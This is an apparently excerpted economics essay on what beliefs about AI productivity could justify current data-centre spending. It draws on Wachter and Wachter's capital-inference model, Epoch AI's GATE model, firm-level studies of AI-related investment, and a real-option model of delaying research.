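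Still, a crash does not prove that the original belief was foolish. We have to judge the builders by what they could have known when they built. A carrier that expected traffic to double every year, and accepted some risk that it would not, may have made a reasonable bet that failed. One that in 1999 still planned for traffic to double every 100 days had less excuse, because Coffman and Odlyzko had already published better figures.

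### Under-investment and over-investment in the same transition

Firms made both kinds of error with the internet in the late 1990s. Newspapers put copies of their print editions online, while new carriers laid far more fibre than anyone would use for years. Both groups expected the internet to grow, but they had different things to lose.

The risk of cannibalising its existing sales restrains an incumbent but not an entrant, and debt can make the entrant even more willing to invest. Suppose an entrant's project costs 100 and will be worth either 180 or nothing. The project breaks even if the probability of success is 56%. But if the owners put in only 20 and borrow 80, promising to repay 100, they gain 60 from success and lose 20 from failure, so they should want to build at any probability above 25%. The lenders need a probability of at least 80% to break even. When a heavily indebted entrant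 builds, its spending may therefore be better evidence of its lenders' confidence than of its managers'.

Suppliers are exposed in another way, because their sales depend on how fast their customers are growing. Barbarino and Jovanovic extend their model to include an industry that makes the capital equipment. Its profits rise while its customers add capacity and disappear when those customers stop, even if all their existing networks stay busy. During the boom, equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent carriers money to buy their products. The suppliers were partly financing their own sales, so those sales were weaker evidence of independent demand than they appeared.

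The asymmetry is a tendency, with exceptions. Polaroid, an incumbent, may well have spent too much on digital imaging. The studies also come from different industries, so none of them measures under-investment by incumbents and over-investment by entrants within a single market. But they give an observer good reason not to add the two groups' spending together and treat the total as an average opinion. In 1999, an observer would have inferred from the carriers' spending that the internet was about to generate enormous revenue, and from the newspapers' caution that it would change their business slowly. Traffic took years to fill the fibre, while newspapers lost most of their classified advertising to websites over the following decade.

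## What beliefs would justify the spending on AI data centres?

In the late 1990s, many telecommunications carriers built networks in the belief that traffic would double every 100 days, which outsiders could check against actual traffic. Wachter and Wachter try to infer the belief behind today's spending on AI data centres. Anyone can repeat the arithmetic behind their estimate of a 2.7-fold rise in AI-sector productivity, changing one assumption at a time. The spending supports a belief in a large and profitable AI industry, but the paper's most dramatic growth figures depend on an assumption about the years after 2027.

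### How productivity determines investment

Wachter and Wachter divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. The AI sector's yearly output, Y, depends on its capital, K, and its productivity, z:

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

In the model, α, the share of output that goes to the owners of capital, is one-third, so each additional dollar of capital adds less output than the one before. Productivity normally stays constant but occasionally jumps in a "rare boom", which happens only in the AI sector.

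Investors in the model require a return of 15% a year, and AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year. A dollar invested today therefore has to become $1.15 in a year. The equipment will still be worth 75 cents, so it has to earn the other 40 cents during the year. Firms keep building until an extra dollar of capital earns exactly that much:

α × (z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ

Here r is the required return and δ is the yearly loss of value. Economists call this a first-order condition because it holds when building slightly more or less would not raise profits. This version applies when firms expect no further boom.

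The return on an extra dollar of capital depends on productivity and capital only through their ratio, z/K. If investors require a return of 40 cents and a boom multiplies productivity by 2.7, an extra dollar will earn more than that until firms have also multiplied their capital by 2.7. The same is true if investors require 35 or 50 cents, as long as they require the same amount before and after the boom. An outsider can therefore infer the size of the boom from the growth of capital without knowing the required return, estimates of which range from 10% to 25%.

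The required return cancels out of the calculation only if it stayed the same. If it had fallen from 15% to 10%, firms would want 22% more capital even without any gain in productivity, and the inferred boom would shrink from 2.7 to about 2.2. Wachter and Wachter argue that the required return has, if anything, risen, which would make the inferred boom larger.

### The calculation behind the 2.7

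The five largest American spenders invested $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that this investment only replaced worn-out capital. If a quarter of the capital wears out each year, the firms must have owned $155 billion / 0.25 = $620 billion of capital.

From 2024 to 2027, the same firms are expected to invest 226 + 381 + 755 + 1,090 = $2,452 billion. Wachter and Wachter treat all of it as a response to a boom that happened before 2024. In their simplified version, firms catch up in the first year and then replace what wears out. If M is the multiple by which productivity rose, total investment is

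620 × [0.25 + (M − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × M] = 2,452

The first term in the brackets replaces the old capital that wears out in the first year, the second adds the new capital, and the third maintains the larger stock for three more years. Solving for M gives

M = (2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75 ≈ 2.69

If spending had stayed at $155 billion a year, M would be exactly 1.

The firms had spent only $607 billion of the $2,452 billion by the end of 2025. Wachter and Wachter's estimate of spending in 2027 makes up 44% of the total.

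The result also depends on when the firms catch up. Their real spending has risen every year. If we add each year's spending to the capital stock and subtract a quarter for wear, the firms will own about $2,160 billion of capital at the end of 2027, or 3.5 times their initial stock. In slides that accompany the paper, Wachter and Wachter get a multiple of 3.4 to 5.0 when most of the catching up happens late.

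Slower depreciation lowers the multiple. An average rate of 15%, which allows for long-lived buildings and power equipment, gives 2.2.

The multiple also depends heavily on the starting point, because the 2022 figure of $155 billion includes Amazon's warehouses and other spending that had little to do with AI. If half of that total was such spending and continued unchanged, the same formula gives a multiple of about 4.4. When Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each firm, the results range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. A single AI boom should have affected the firms more equally, so much of this difference probably reflects what each firm owned in 2022. The planned spending is therefore consistent with a multiple anywhere between about two and five.

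### Three scenarios and a coin flip

Wachter and Wachter's growth forecast depends on what happens after 2027, which they cannot infer from the spending data. They therefore assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030, which gives three scenarios.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
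| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Jessica Wachter explained the 50% in an interview published as The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026). She said that nobody knows what will happen, and that "the best way to model nobody knows is a coin flip".

An even chance that productivity will nearly triple in a given year is a strong assumption, and someone who knows nothing about AI's future has no particular reason to make it. With the paper's probabilities, the average gain in GDP by 2030 is about 26%. If the yearly chance of a boom were 10% instead, the average gain would fall to about 8.5%, although the spending data would be the same.

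For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter use a probability of about 4% a year, derived from share prices. They estimate that investors expect dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to grow by 7% a year in the long run, and they choose the probability that makes the AI sector grow at the same rate. But the index also includes banks, drug companies and retailers, so this is at best a rough guide to what investors expect from AI.

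Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, recommends basing decisions on the moderate scenario and treats the other two as unlikely extremes. The paper, by contrast, gives those two a combined probability of 75%. The newsletter's judgement is sensible, though, because only the moderate scenario follows from the spending without the coin flips.

The moderate scenario falls far short of transformative AI. In the interview, Wachter compared its yearly effect on the economy to that of the 1990s information technology boom. Even the scenario named "transformative" adds only 20% to GDP, whereas income per person in Britain rose by about 70% over the 80 years of the first industrial revolution. Only the singularity scenario comes close, with a gain of 58% in seven years. Managers could therefore be right to spend $2,452 billion without expecting anything like an industrial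 revolution.

Continued spending at the 2027 rate would reveal more about what firms expect. In the moderate scenario, the firms need only $441 billion a year after 2030 to replace worn-out capital, 60% less than the $1,090 billion estimated for 2027. If they kept investing at the 2027 rate indefinitely, they could maintain about $4,360 billion of capital, seven times what they had in 2022. In the model, firms want that much capital only after a second boom.

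### Booms that have happened and booms that firms hope for

Wachter and Wachter attribute the whole increase in investment to a boom that has already happened. But firms also build more when they think a boom may be coming. Suppose they see a probability p that productivity will be B times higher next year. By the paper's formula, the capital they want today is multiplied by

[1 − p + p × B^(2/3)]^1.5

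The table uses this formula to find other beliefs that would justify the same 2.7-fold increase in capital.

| Rise in productivity so far | What firms expect next year |
|---|---|
| 2.7 times | No further rise |
| 1.9 times | 50% chance of another 1.9-fold rise |
| None | 50% chance of a 4.9-fold rise |
| None | 10% chance of a 33-fold rise |

A manager in the first row thinks today's AI is very valuable and expects nothing more, while a manager in the last row thinks today's AI has added nothing but sees a small chance of something close to transformative AI within a year. Both want the same number of data centres. As with spending as insurance, an outsider cannot tell from the spending alone how likely managers think the gains are and how large they expect them to be.

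Wachter and Wachter choose the first row by assuming that nobody foresees the coin flips before 2028. They admit that this is unrealistic and that some of the spending may be in anticipation of later booms, in which case the boom so far was smaller. In their slides, they cite contracts to supply computing power from 2027 as possible examples. Most managers probably hold a mixture of these beliefs.

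The model also understates the cost of betting on an unlikely boom. In its simplest version, firms can turn surplus capital back into cash at no loss if the boom does not arrive. In practice, spending on a data centre is largely irreversible, so a manager who expects to lose money on surplus capacity needs a higher probability of a boom, or a larger payoff from one, than the table suggests.

### What if the managers are wrong?

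If managers invest to make a profit, the multiple of 2.7 describes what they believe. Wachter and Wachter list three ways the true gain could be smaller. Managers may be caught up in a bubble, as many were with optical fibre. They may have chosen the wrong technical path, for example if larger models stop improving as fast as they have so far. Or the firms may together build too much, even if each is responding reasonably to what the others are doing.

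Under the first two explanations, managers expect a boom and are mistaken. The third undermines the inference from their spending to their beliefs. Suppose five cloud companies agree that customers will spend $1 trillion a year, and each expects to win 30% of it. Together they will build capacity for $1.5 trillion. An outsider who adds up their spending will infer that they expect a $1.5 trillion market, although all five expect $1 trillion.

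Wachter and Wachter answer this objection with their firm-by-firm results. Even if every company expects to be the only survivor, each must expect its AI business to become at least twice as productive. But part of that expected gain could come from winning competitors' customers, which raises a company's income without making AI more useful, so it should not count towards GDP growth.

When a listener to the interview asked whether the paper simply assumes that the investments are rational, Wachter agreed that it does. She defended the assumption by saying that America's largest companies have allocated capital well over the past 20 years or so. Teddy Downey, the interviewer, replied that Meta had failed with nearly every large project it had not acquired, such as its virtual-reality "metaverse". Wachter also thinks it is rare but not unprecedented for a large company to triple its productivity,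 though she said she still had to collect some of the data.

Another listener asked about government bailouts. Managers who expect the government to rescue them if the investment fails can justify the spending with a smaller boom. The model doesn't include bailouts, and Wachter called the idea "ridiculous".

Wachter and Wachter call their estimate a lower bound on one slide and an upper bound on another, and both can be right. Firms that expect to make more than the minimum return must believe in a boom larger than 2.7, so the figure is a lower bound on their beliefs. If those firms are too optimistic, it is also an upper bound on the real gain. Neither bound is certain, since a company that builds data centres as insurance may expect less than 2.7, and managers can be too pessimistic.

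### Higher prices and earlier payments

Wachter and Wachter do not adjust for inflation, because they expect general prices to rise by only 8–12% between 2024 and 2027. But the price of memory chips, which every AI server needs in large quantities, has risen far more. According to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), contract prices for the main type of server memory rose by 64% in the second half of 2025 and were likely to rise by another 270% in 2026. Together, those increases would make the same chip about six times as expensive.

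In August, TrendForce estimated that memory would make up 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, and it expected their total spending to grow by 50% in 2027. For every $100 they spend in 2026, $47 would go on memory and $53 on everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150, with $102 on memory and $48 on everything else. Memory would then account for all of the growth in spending, yet TrendForce expects the supply of memory for servers to grow by only 27%.

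These shares are probably too high. 68% of TrendForce's August forecast for nine large cloud companies is about $940 billion. Gartner (2026), another research firm, forecasts just over $1 trillion of memory revenue for the whole world in 2027, and makers of phones and personal computers need memory too. But Gartner also describes a stronger rise in memory prices than expected, so the two firms agree on the direction.

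The companies' own figures suggest that higher component prices had a smaller effect in 2026. TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) attributes about $25 billion of Microsoft's $190 billion spending outlook in May to more expensive components. Meta raised its 2026 guidance by $10 billion in April and gave higher component prices as the main reason. Dell's revenue from AI servers doubled in the year to July 2026, and EconoTimes reports that Dell attributed this mainly to selling more machines. The spending therefore still bought much more capacity up to mid-2026, though prices matter more for the 2027 forecasts.

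In October, TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 growth in capital spending by the nine largest cloud providers from 50% to 60%, which adds about $96 billion. 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026) reports that the change reflects higher prices and suppliers' demands for payment in advance. A prepayment moves spending from a later year into 2027 without adding any capacity, so an outsider would be wrong to read the higher forecast as a sign of growing confidence in AI.

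Spending is still good evidence that a company expects high income, even when higher prices account for part of it. If each dollar spent has to bring in 40 cents in the first year, a server that costs $1 million has to earn $400,000 in that year. If the price rises to $1.4 million and the company still buys the server, it must expect to earn at least $560,000. Some of that income may come from the shortage itself, since an owner of scarce chips can charge customers more.

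### How much the data centres have to earn

Although the required return dropped out of the productivity calculation, it does affect how much money the data centres have to make. By the end of 2027, the five firms will own about $2,160 billion of capital if each year's spending matches the forecasts. Each dollar of that capital has to earn 40 cents a year after electricity and staff costs, or about $865 billion in total. The total would be about $760 billion if investors required a 10% return, and about $1,080 billion if they required 25%.

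Wachter and Wachter put the figure at $680 billion in the moderate scenario, because they assume that the firms catch up early and that more of the new capital wears out before 2028. It rises to $1,830 billion in the transformative scenario and $4,930 billion in the singularity. They estimate that the firms' older assets already earned about $240 billion a year before the boom. The firms therefore need roughly $440–620 billion in additional income a year to justify what they plan to build by 2027.

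This estimate is less sensitive to the assumed depreciation rate than the multiple of 2.7 is. With depreciation of 15%, the multiple falls to 2.2, but the income the capital has to earn falls only from $865 billion to about $805 billion. Equipment that lasts longer has to earn less each year, but the firms also have more of it.

The sales needed to produce this income are harder to estimate. Because capital receives one-third of output in the model, $680 billion of income requires about $2,040 billion of output. One-third is the usual figure for the whole economy, but data centres need a lot of equipment and few workers. If capital received two-thirds of the AI sector's output, $1,020 billion would be enough, and the extra GDP in the moderate scenario would be about half as large.

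Microsoft's AI business, for example, was earning revenue at a rate of $37 billion a year in March 2026, up 123% from a year earlier. Based on Wachter and Wachter's figures for its spending, Microsoft's new capital would need to earn about $150 billion a year by 2028. If AI revenue kept growing at the same rate, it would reach about $184 billion a year by March 2028, which could cover the required income and some of the running costs. To justify the spending, Microsoft's managers therefore need to expect about two more years of revenue growth above 100% a year, or slower growth that lasts longer, but they don't need to believe that AI will replace most workers.

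Signed contracts support part of this belief. Early in 2026, customers had agreed to pay Microsoft $627 billion, Oracle $553 billion and Google's cloud business $460 billion for future services. If the companies deliver those services over five years, they will receive about $330 billion a year, while their capital would have to earn about $460 billion a year by 2028. That is a substantial start, and Alphabet also earns money from its data centres through advertising. But the contracts cover ordinary cloud services as well as AI, and the companies have to pay running costs out of the $330 billion. Some of the largest customers are AI developers, which can pay only if their own revenue keeps growing or investors keep funding them.

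### A model in which firms spend far too little

GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and economic growth, raises the opposite worry, that firms are investing too little. In June 2025, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho 2025) reported that the model put the best level of AI investment for that year at $25 trillion. The five American firms spent $381 billion, about 1.5% of that amount.

In the model described in *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's technical paper, investment buys computing power and pays for research into better chips and software. More computing power lets AI do a growing share of human work, which makes the economy larger and provides more money to invest. A single imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to give people the most valuable consumption over time.

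The planner invests so much because full automation would be very valuable. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would produce much of that value. If it produced only half, having it one year sooner would be worth about $25 trillion. A planner who thinks more computing power will bring full automation sooner should therefore pay a great deal for that computing power.

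Potlogea and Ho tried to explain why nobody invests on this scale. One possible reason is that AI companies receive only a small part of the benefit of their research, but adding this to the model hardly changed its figure for 2025 investment. The adjustment applies to research, so the planner still counts the full benefit of buying chips, which may explain the small effect.

They then also had the planner assume a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks. Together, the two changes lowered investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. That is still more than $15 trillion, or about 40 times what the five firms spent.

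But GATE's pessimistic case is only mildly pessimistic. With the model's default settings, the world economy may grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. The planner never considers that AI might raise output by only a few percent, as many economists expect. A real manager who takes that possibility seriously would invest much less.

Potlogea and Ho suggest other explanations, including future regulation, high taxes on AI profits, the cost of automating physical work and investors' reluctance to believe in drastic change. They cannot say which matters most, and they acknowledge that investors may see mistakes in the model that they themselves missed. They also consider GATE's default forecast of 23% world growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Still, they conclude that the results are some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

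GATE's planner is a poor stand-in for a company. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub points out that GATE leaves out differences between what is best for society and what is profitable for a firm. Some of these differences would increase investment. For example, firms may overspend early to improve their chances of a future monopoly. Companies also ignore some of the harm that AI could do, such as helping people make biological weapons, so a planner who counted that harm might prefer slower development. Because GATE has no competing firms, it cannot show how much of today's spending is meant to get ahead of rivals.

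Firms also could not have spent anything close to GATE's $25 trillion on computing power in 2025, even after subtracting the share that would go to research and new factories. Gartner expects the world's chip makers to earn $1.6 trillion from chips of every kind in 2026. Low spending compared with GATE is therefore weak evidence that managers doubt AI's potential.

The same $381 billion looks reckless to someone with modest expectations of AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise American productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. That is worth roughly $210 billion a year after ten years in a $30 trillion economy. Even if the five firms captured all of it, they would fall well short of the additional $440–620 billion a year they need by 2028. Sales abroad would narrow the gap, but customers would still have to hand over nearly all their gains from AI.

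Forecasts of AI's effect on yearly growth range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Because the range is so wide, the result of comparing the spending with a single model depends more on the model chosen than on the firms. The comparisons are more useful for ruling out beliefs. Managers who invest for profit and agree with Acemoglu would not plan to spend over $1 trillion in 2027. Managers who expected AI to do most human work within a few years, and their own companies to collect much of the value, would probably try to spend more than they do, if they could get the chips and the money. The spending is consistent with beliefs between those extremes, such as expecting a very profitable cloud business or seeing a modest chance of transformative AI.

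## How have companies outside the AI industry changed their investment?

The spending on data centres is consistent with a belief that AI will be a very profitable industry, but most banks, hospitals, factories and shops have not joined the investment boom. Their restraint is hard to interpret, because a manager who expected radical change could have good reason to invest either more or less.

A cement maker would sell more if AI made the economy much richer, while a bank that expected AI to replace half its staff would want fewer offices. Suppose a new cement plant earns $10 million in its first year and investors require a 10% return. The plant is worth $125 million if its income then grows by 2% a year, and $250 million if it grows by 6%. But faster growth would probably also raise interest rates. If investors then required a 14% return, the plant would be worth $125 million even with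 6% growth.

### Firms that sound positive about AI

Official statistics have no category for AI investment, so economists identify the relevant firms in other ways. In *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026), a letter from the San Francisco Fed (a regional bank of the US central bank), Aakash Kalyani and Huiyu Li use what managers say on quarterly earnings calls. They study listed American companies, which account for about 60% of business investment.

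They find every sentence in a call that contains a phrase such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "ChatGPT". They then subtract the number of negative words in those sentences from the number of positive words, and divide by the total number of sentences in the call. A call of 400 sentences with 18 positive and 6 negative words would score 12/400, or 0.03. A firm counts as AI-positive in a quarter if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average for 2012 to 2025. Almost no firms met this standard in 2016, but nearly 25% did by the third quarter of 2025.

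In 2023, AI-positive firms' capital spending grew more slowly than other firms'. It then began to grow faster, and in the first three quarters of 2025 the gap was about 25 percentage points. Since early 2024, AI-positive firms have accounted for all the growth in listed companies' capital spending and R&D, while other firms' combined capital spending has fallen slightly. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, so other firms' capital spending fell further in real terms.

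Most of this growth came from very few companies. AI-positive firms contributed 11 percentage points to capex growth in 2025, and 10 of those points came from AI-positive firms in the top 1% of all firms by assets. For R&D, these large firms contributed seven of the eight points. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta accounted for most of the large firms' contribution, so the result again mainly reflects the data-centre build-out.

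Kalyani and Li conclude that many AI-positive firms did not increase their investment significantly. The smaller firms' contribution to investment growth supports this conclusion, since it did not accelerate after 2023. The one remaining percentage point doesn't prove it, because a group's contribution is its share of total investment multiplied by its growth. One point could mean 10% growth among firms that make up a tenth of investment, or 2% among firms that make up half.

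A firm can spend more on AI without increasing its own capex. The smaller AI-positive firms say on their calls that they use AI to develop products and serve customers, and they can rent the computing power to do it. The hyperscalers' capex therefore includes much of the equipment that other companies use.

The scores do not show that optimism causes investment, because a chief executive who has just approved an expensive data centre has to defend it to shareholders and so will speak well of AI. Managers' comments on calls do reflect their plans. *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies* finds that a score based on what they say about future capex predicts actual capex for up to nine quarters. But the AI score puts firms that fear AI in the same group as firms that ignore it. A publisher convinced that AI will destroy its business would not count as AI-positive, although it may expect more change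 than the optimists do.

### Does uncertainty about AI make firms wait?

Economists can also identify affected firms by the work their employees do. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang built the first measure of how exposed each company's workforce is to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). An accounting firm would probably score much higher than a quarry.

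According to Tewari, *Awaiting the Prompt?* (Gandhi, Kedia and colleagues, 2026) finds that firms with workforces more exposed to AI reduced investment after the release of a popular AI assistant in late 2022, and attributes this to uncertainty and the option to wait. Tewari doesn't give the size of the effect or the comparison behind it. The finding is therefore a reason to consider that firms may be delaying investment, but it doesn't show that waiting has reduced investment by much.

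Share prices are evidence against another possible explanation, that exposed firms cut investment because they expected lower profits. Eisfeldt and her colleagues built a portfolio that gains when exposed firms' shares outperform those of less exposed firms, and it earned 5% in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Bond prices suggest that uncertainty rose as well. *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* (Gandhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026), another paper by some of the same economists, examines the bonds of American non-financial companies from 2021 to 2024. After ChatGPT's release, companies whose workforces were one standard deviation more exposed to AI had bond yields almost 0.08 percentage points higher relative to government bonds. Analysts also disagreed more about exposed companies' earnings, and option prices implied larger swings in those companies' shares.

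Shareholders and lenders can react differently to the same news because a lender gets no more than the agreed interest, however well the company does. A wider range of possible outcomes can therefore make shares more valuable and bonds riskier. Gandhi and colleagues argue that firms gained the chance to replace labour with AI but did not know what it would cost, whether it would work or how competitors would respond.

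A firm may gain by postponing a valuable opportunity with an uncertain payoff, so waiting could explain why investment has fallen while share prices have risen. Another possible explanation is that firms will need fewer employees, which can make them more valuable while reducing the number of desks and computers they need. If firms are waiting, investment should recover once they have learned more about AI, but it should stay low if they simply need less equipment.

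Higher borrowing costs probably explain little, since an increase of 0.08 percentage points adds only $80,000 a year to the interest on $100 million of debt. The general rise in American interest rates in 2022 and 2023 is a more serious complication, because it could have affected exposed firms differently from other firms for reasons unrelated to AI.

If many firms were waiting, national statistics might also show it. *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty* (Reyes, 2026) measures uncertainty with an index, the share of newspaper articles that discuss AI, the economy and uncertainty together. Because the same news can raise both hopes and doubts, Reyes removes the part of the index that moves with general coverage of AI and the economy, then keeps the remainder only for months with a known AI event, such as a major model release or a new regulation.

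In data from 2016 to April 2025, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI uncertainty lowered hours worked in the United States by nearly 0.2% and average hourly earnings by about 0.1%. Employment hardly changed, and industrial production fell only slightly before recovering. In *Uncertainty* (2026), Reyes concludes that AI uncertainty works mainly through the threat of automation, which weakens workers' position when they bargain over pay, rather than by making firms postpone investment or hiring.

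This conclusion is in some tension with the idea that exposed firms are waiting, but it does not test that idea directly, because Reyes does not report results for capex. Industrial production is a poor substitute for capex, because rising orders for data-centre equipment could offset falling orders from other buyers, and because many firms buy imported machines.

Reyes also argues that uncertainty about AI tends to persist because each advance can raise new questions instead of settling old ones. By Bernanke's reasoning, a firm gains little by waiting if uncertainty is unlikely to shrink soon. Lasting doubt about AI could therefore leave investment almost unchanged, while brief doubt that managers expected to end could delay much of it.

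### Firms whose shares rise with AI use

Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, identify affected firms from their share prices. Their data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to hundreds of AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. They combine the weekly growth in the amount of text processed, the money spent and the number of users into a single AI factor. For each firm, they then use 26 weeks of data to estimate

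share return = a + β × AI factor + b × market return + error

Both returns are measured relative to a safe investment. The coefficient β, the firm's AI beta, describes how much the firm's shares tend to rise when AI use grows unusually fast, after allowing for movements in the whole market. Health companies have a negative beta on average, and their shares return about 0.5% less in a week when the AI factor is one standard deviation higher.

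The economists took each firm's beta from late September 2025 and compared its capex over three later quarters, ending by June 2026, with the same quarters a year earlier. Among 1,323 listed American firms, a beta one standard deviation higher was associated with about 9.6% more capex (their figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 15%). They found no significant link between beta and R&D after controlling for industry and company characteristics such as size and past sales growth.

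This association does not show that expectations of AI caused the investment. Shares in a company that makes cooling equipment for data centres rise with AI use, but the company may build a factory to meet existing orders. Investors may also buy a company's shares because they already expect it to expand. Comparing firms within the same industry reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. The sample also isn't limited to firms outside the AI industry.

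It is also unclear what the AI beta measures. Borri and colleagues ran six tests of whether it predicted later mentions of AI agents or AI deployment in firms' official filings, and found a significant link in only one. A high AI beta may therefore be a better sign that a firm sells to the AI industry than that it uses AI itself. Even without controls, the beta explains only about 3% of the differences in capex growth between firms.

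A second beta, based only on agentic AI, predicted those mentions much better. Agentic AI carries out multi-step tasks using other software. Firms with a higher agentic beta did not invest significantly more once the economists accounted for the broad AI beta, but their job ads grew about 4% less over six months. Some firms may therefore be responding to AI by hiring fewer people, which would not appear in their capex.

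### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no impact from it over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter did not use it at all. Many of the people deciding whether to invest in AI therefore have little experience of what it can do.

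Most firms plan to spend very little on AI. In the survey of financial executives described in the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, the median firm expected to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026. The mean was $8.3 million because a few very large firms raised it. The median firm in the survey had 118 employees, so $35,000 comes to about $300 per employee.

Such a small purchase is weak evidence of what a firm expects from AI. Suppose a firm with 118 employees pays each of them $80,000 a year, or $9.4 million in total. If AI saved just 0.4% of their time, the firm would recover its $35,000 within a year. Managers would therefore approve the purchase whether they expected a minor improvement in office software or a transformed economy.

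The executives in the survey expected more than that. They attributed an average productivity gain of 1.8% to AI investment in 2025 and expected 3.0% in 2026. The 2025 figure is consistent with the finding that most firms saw no effect. For example, the average would be 1.8% if a fifth of firms gained 9% and the rest gained nothing.

A 3% gain is large for a single year, as American labour productivity has usually grown more slowly than that from all causes combined. But a forecast for 2026 alone doesn't show whether the gains will continue. If AI added 3% every year for 20 years, output per worker would rise by about 80%, which would meet most definitions of transformative AI, whereas AI would have been a useful business tool if the gains stopped after 2026.

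### How the findings can all be true

The studies appear to disagree, with exposed firms cutting investment in one and raising it in another. This is partly because they define exposure differently. One measures how much of a firm's work AI could do, and the other measures whether a firm's shares tend to rise when AI use grows. An accounting firm is more exposed by the first measure, and a maker of electrical transformers by the second. If the accounting firm gives up an office and the transformer maker builds a factory, both results hold.

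The studies also cover different periods. The cuts that Gandhi, Kedia and colleagues describe followed the release of an AI assistant in late 2022, and AI-positive firms still lagged behind others in 2023. As late as October 2024, *AI Hype or Reality?* (Bass, Dueholm and colleagues, 2024) found that talk of AI on earnings calls had risen sharply without a similar rise in capex or R&D. The AI betas predict spending in late 2025 and 2026, when the build-out was much larger. Hyperscalers accounted for most of the later growth and may not be the firms that had held back, so these studies do not establish that firms waited and then invested.

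Firm size also matters, because adding up dollars gives most weight to a few companies, whereas the study of AI betas counts each firm once. Suppose all firms together invest $1,000 billion, of which four giants invest $200 billion. The giants then increase their investment by 50%. The other $800 billion is split equally between firms with higher AI betas, which increase their investment by 6%, and firms with lower ones, which cut theirs by 8%. The gap between these two groups is about what the 9.6% estimate implies between firms with above-average and below-average betas. Total investment rises by about 9%, yet investment outside the four giants falls by 1%. The total therefore hides the differences among ordinary firms. Someone who looked only at the betas could also wrongly infer a general boom.

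Capex also leaves out many of the ways an ordinary firm would prepare for AI, such as subscribing to software, training staff and reorganising. Reorganisation may matter as much for AI as factory layout did for electric motors.

None of these studies separates firms that expect transformative AI from firms that expect ordinary automation. A bank that praises machine learning for detecting card fraud can count as AI-positive, and so can a company planning for superintelligence. The newspaper index combines doubts about regulation, jobs and productivity, and the AI betas reflect investors' reactions to AI use over half a year. The surveys cover recent effects and near-term plans. To tell the two beliefs apart, researchers would have to ask managers how likely they think various levels of output or employment are in, say, 2035, and compare the answers with their firms' investments.

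## Does expecting better AI make firms bring research forward or put it off?

A drug company could search for new compounds this year with today's AI, or in 2028 with better AI that makes the same search much cheaper. Managers who expect rapid progress have a reason to wait, so a low research budget could reflect high hopes for AI. But a company can learn some things only by doing the research, and uncertainty about those things may be a reason to start sooner.

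### Waiting for AI to make research cheaper

Suppose a research project will be worth V and would cost C today. AI lowers the cost at a continuous rate g, so after t years the project would cost C × e^(−gt). If the firm discounts future money at rate r, the value today of starting in t years is

e^(−rt) × [V − C × e^(−gt)]

A later start lowers the cost but postpones the profit. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero shows that the firm should start when

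cost / V = r / (r + g)

If r is 10% and g is 70%, the cost roughly halves every year, and the firm should start when the cost reaches 12.5% of V. A project that costs $50 million today and is worth $100 million should begin in about two years. Starting now would earn the firm $50 million, while waiting is worth about $72 million in today's money.

In the general theory of irreversible investment, firms wait because they are uncertain, but here the firm waits even though it knows exactly what will happen. The table shows the best delay for the same project at different rates of progress.

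| Rate g | Fall in cost each year | Start when cost is this share of V | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 67% | None |
| 20% | 18% | 33% | 2.0 years |
| 35% | 30% | 22% | 2.3 years |
| 70% | 50% | 12.5% | 2.0 years |
| 140% | 75% | 7% | 1.4 years |

The delay is longest at a moderate rate of progress, because very rapid progress soon makes the project so cheap that waiting longer would save little. Managers would therefore postpone this project by two years if they expected its cost to fall by either 18% or 50% a year. An outsider who saw only that they had postponed it could infer that they expect g to be above 10%, the rate above which waiting is worthwhile.

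The formula assumes that nobody else can take the project. As in McDonald and Siegel's model, the risk of losing it works like a higher discount rate. A 26% chance of losing the project to a rival within the first year shortens the best delay from two years to less than six months. At 45%, the firm should start at once.

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, uses rivalry to explain why the governments of the United States and China are accelerating their investment in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, while acknowledging that it could fail catastrophically. Standard theory predicts that such extreme uncertainty will make investors hold back. Tan models the situation as a preemption game in which losses from failure can far exceed the money invested and are linked to the speed of development. In this model, fear of a rival can outweigh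 very strong reasons to wait.

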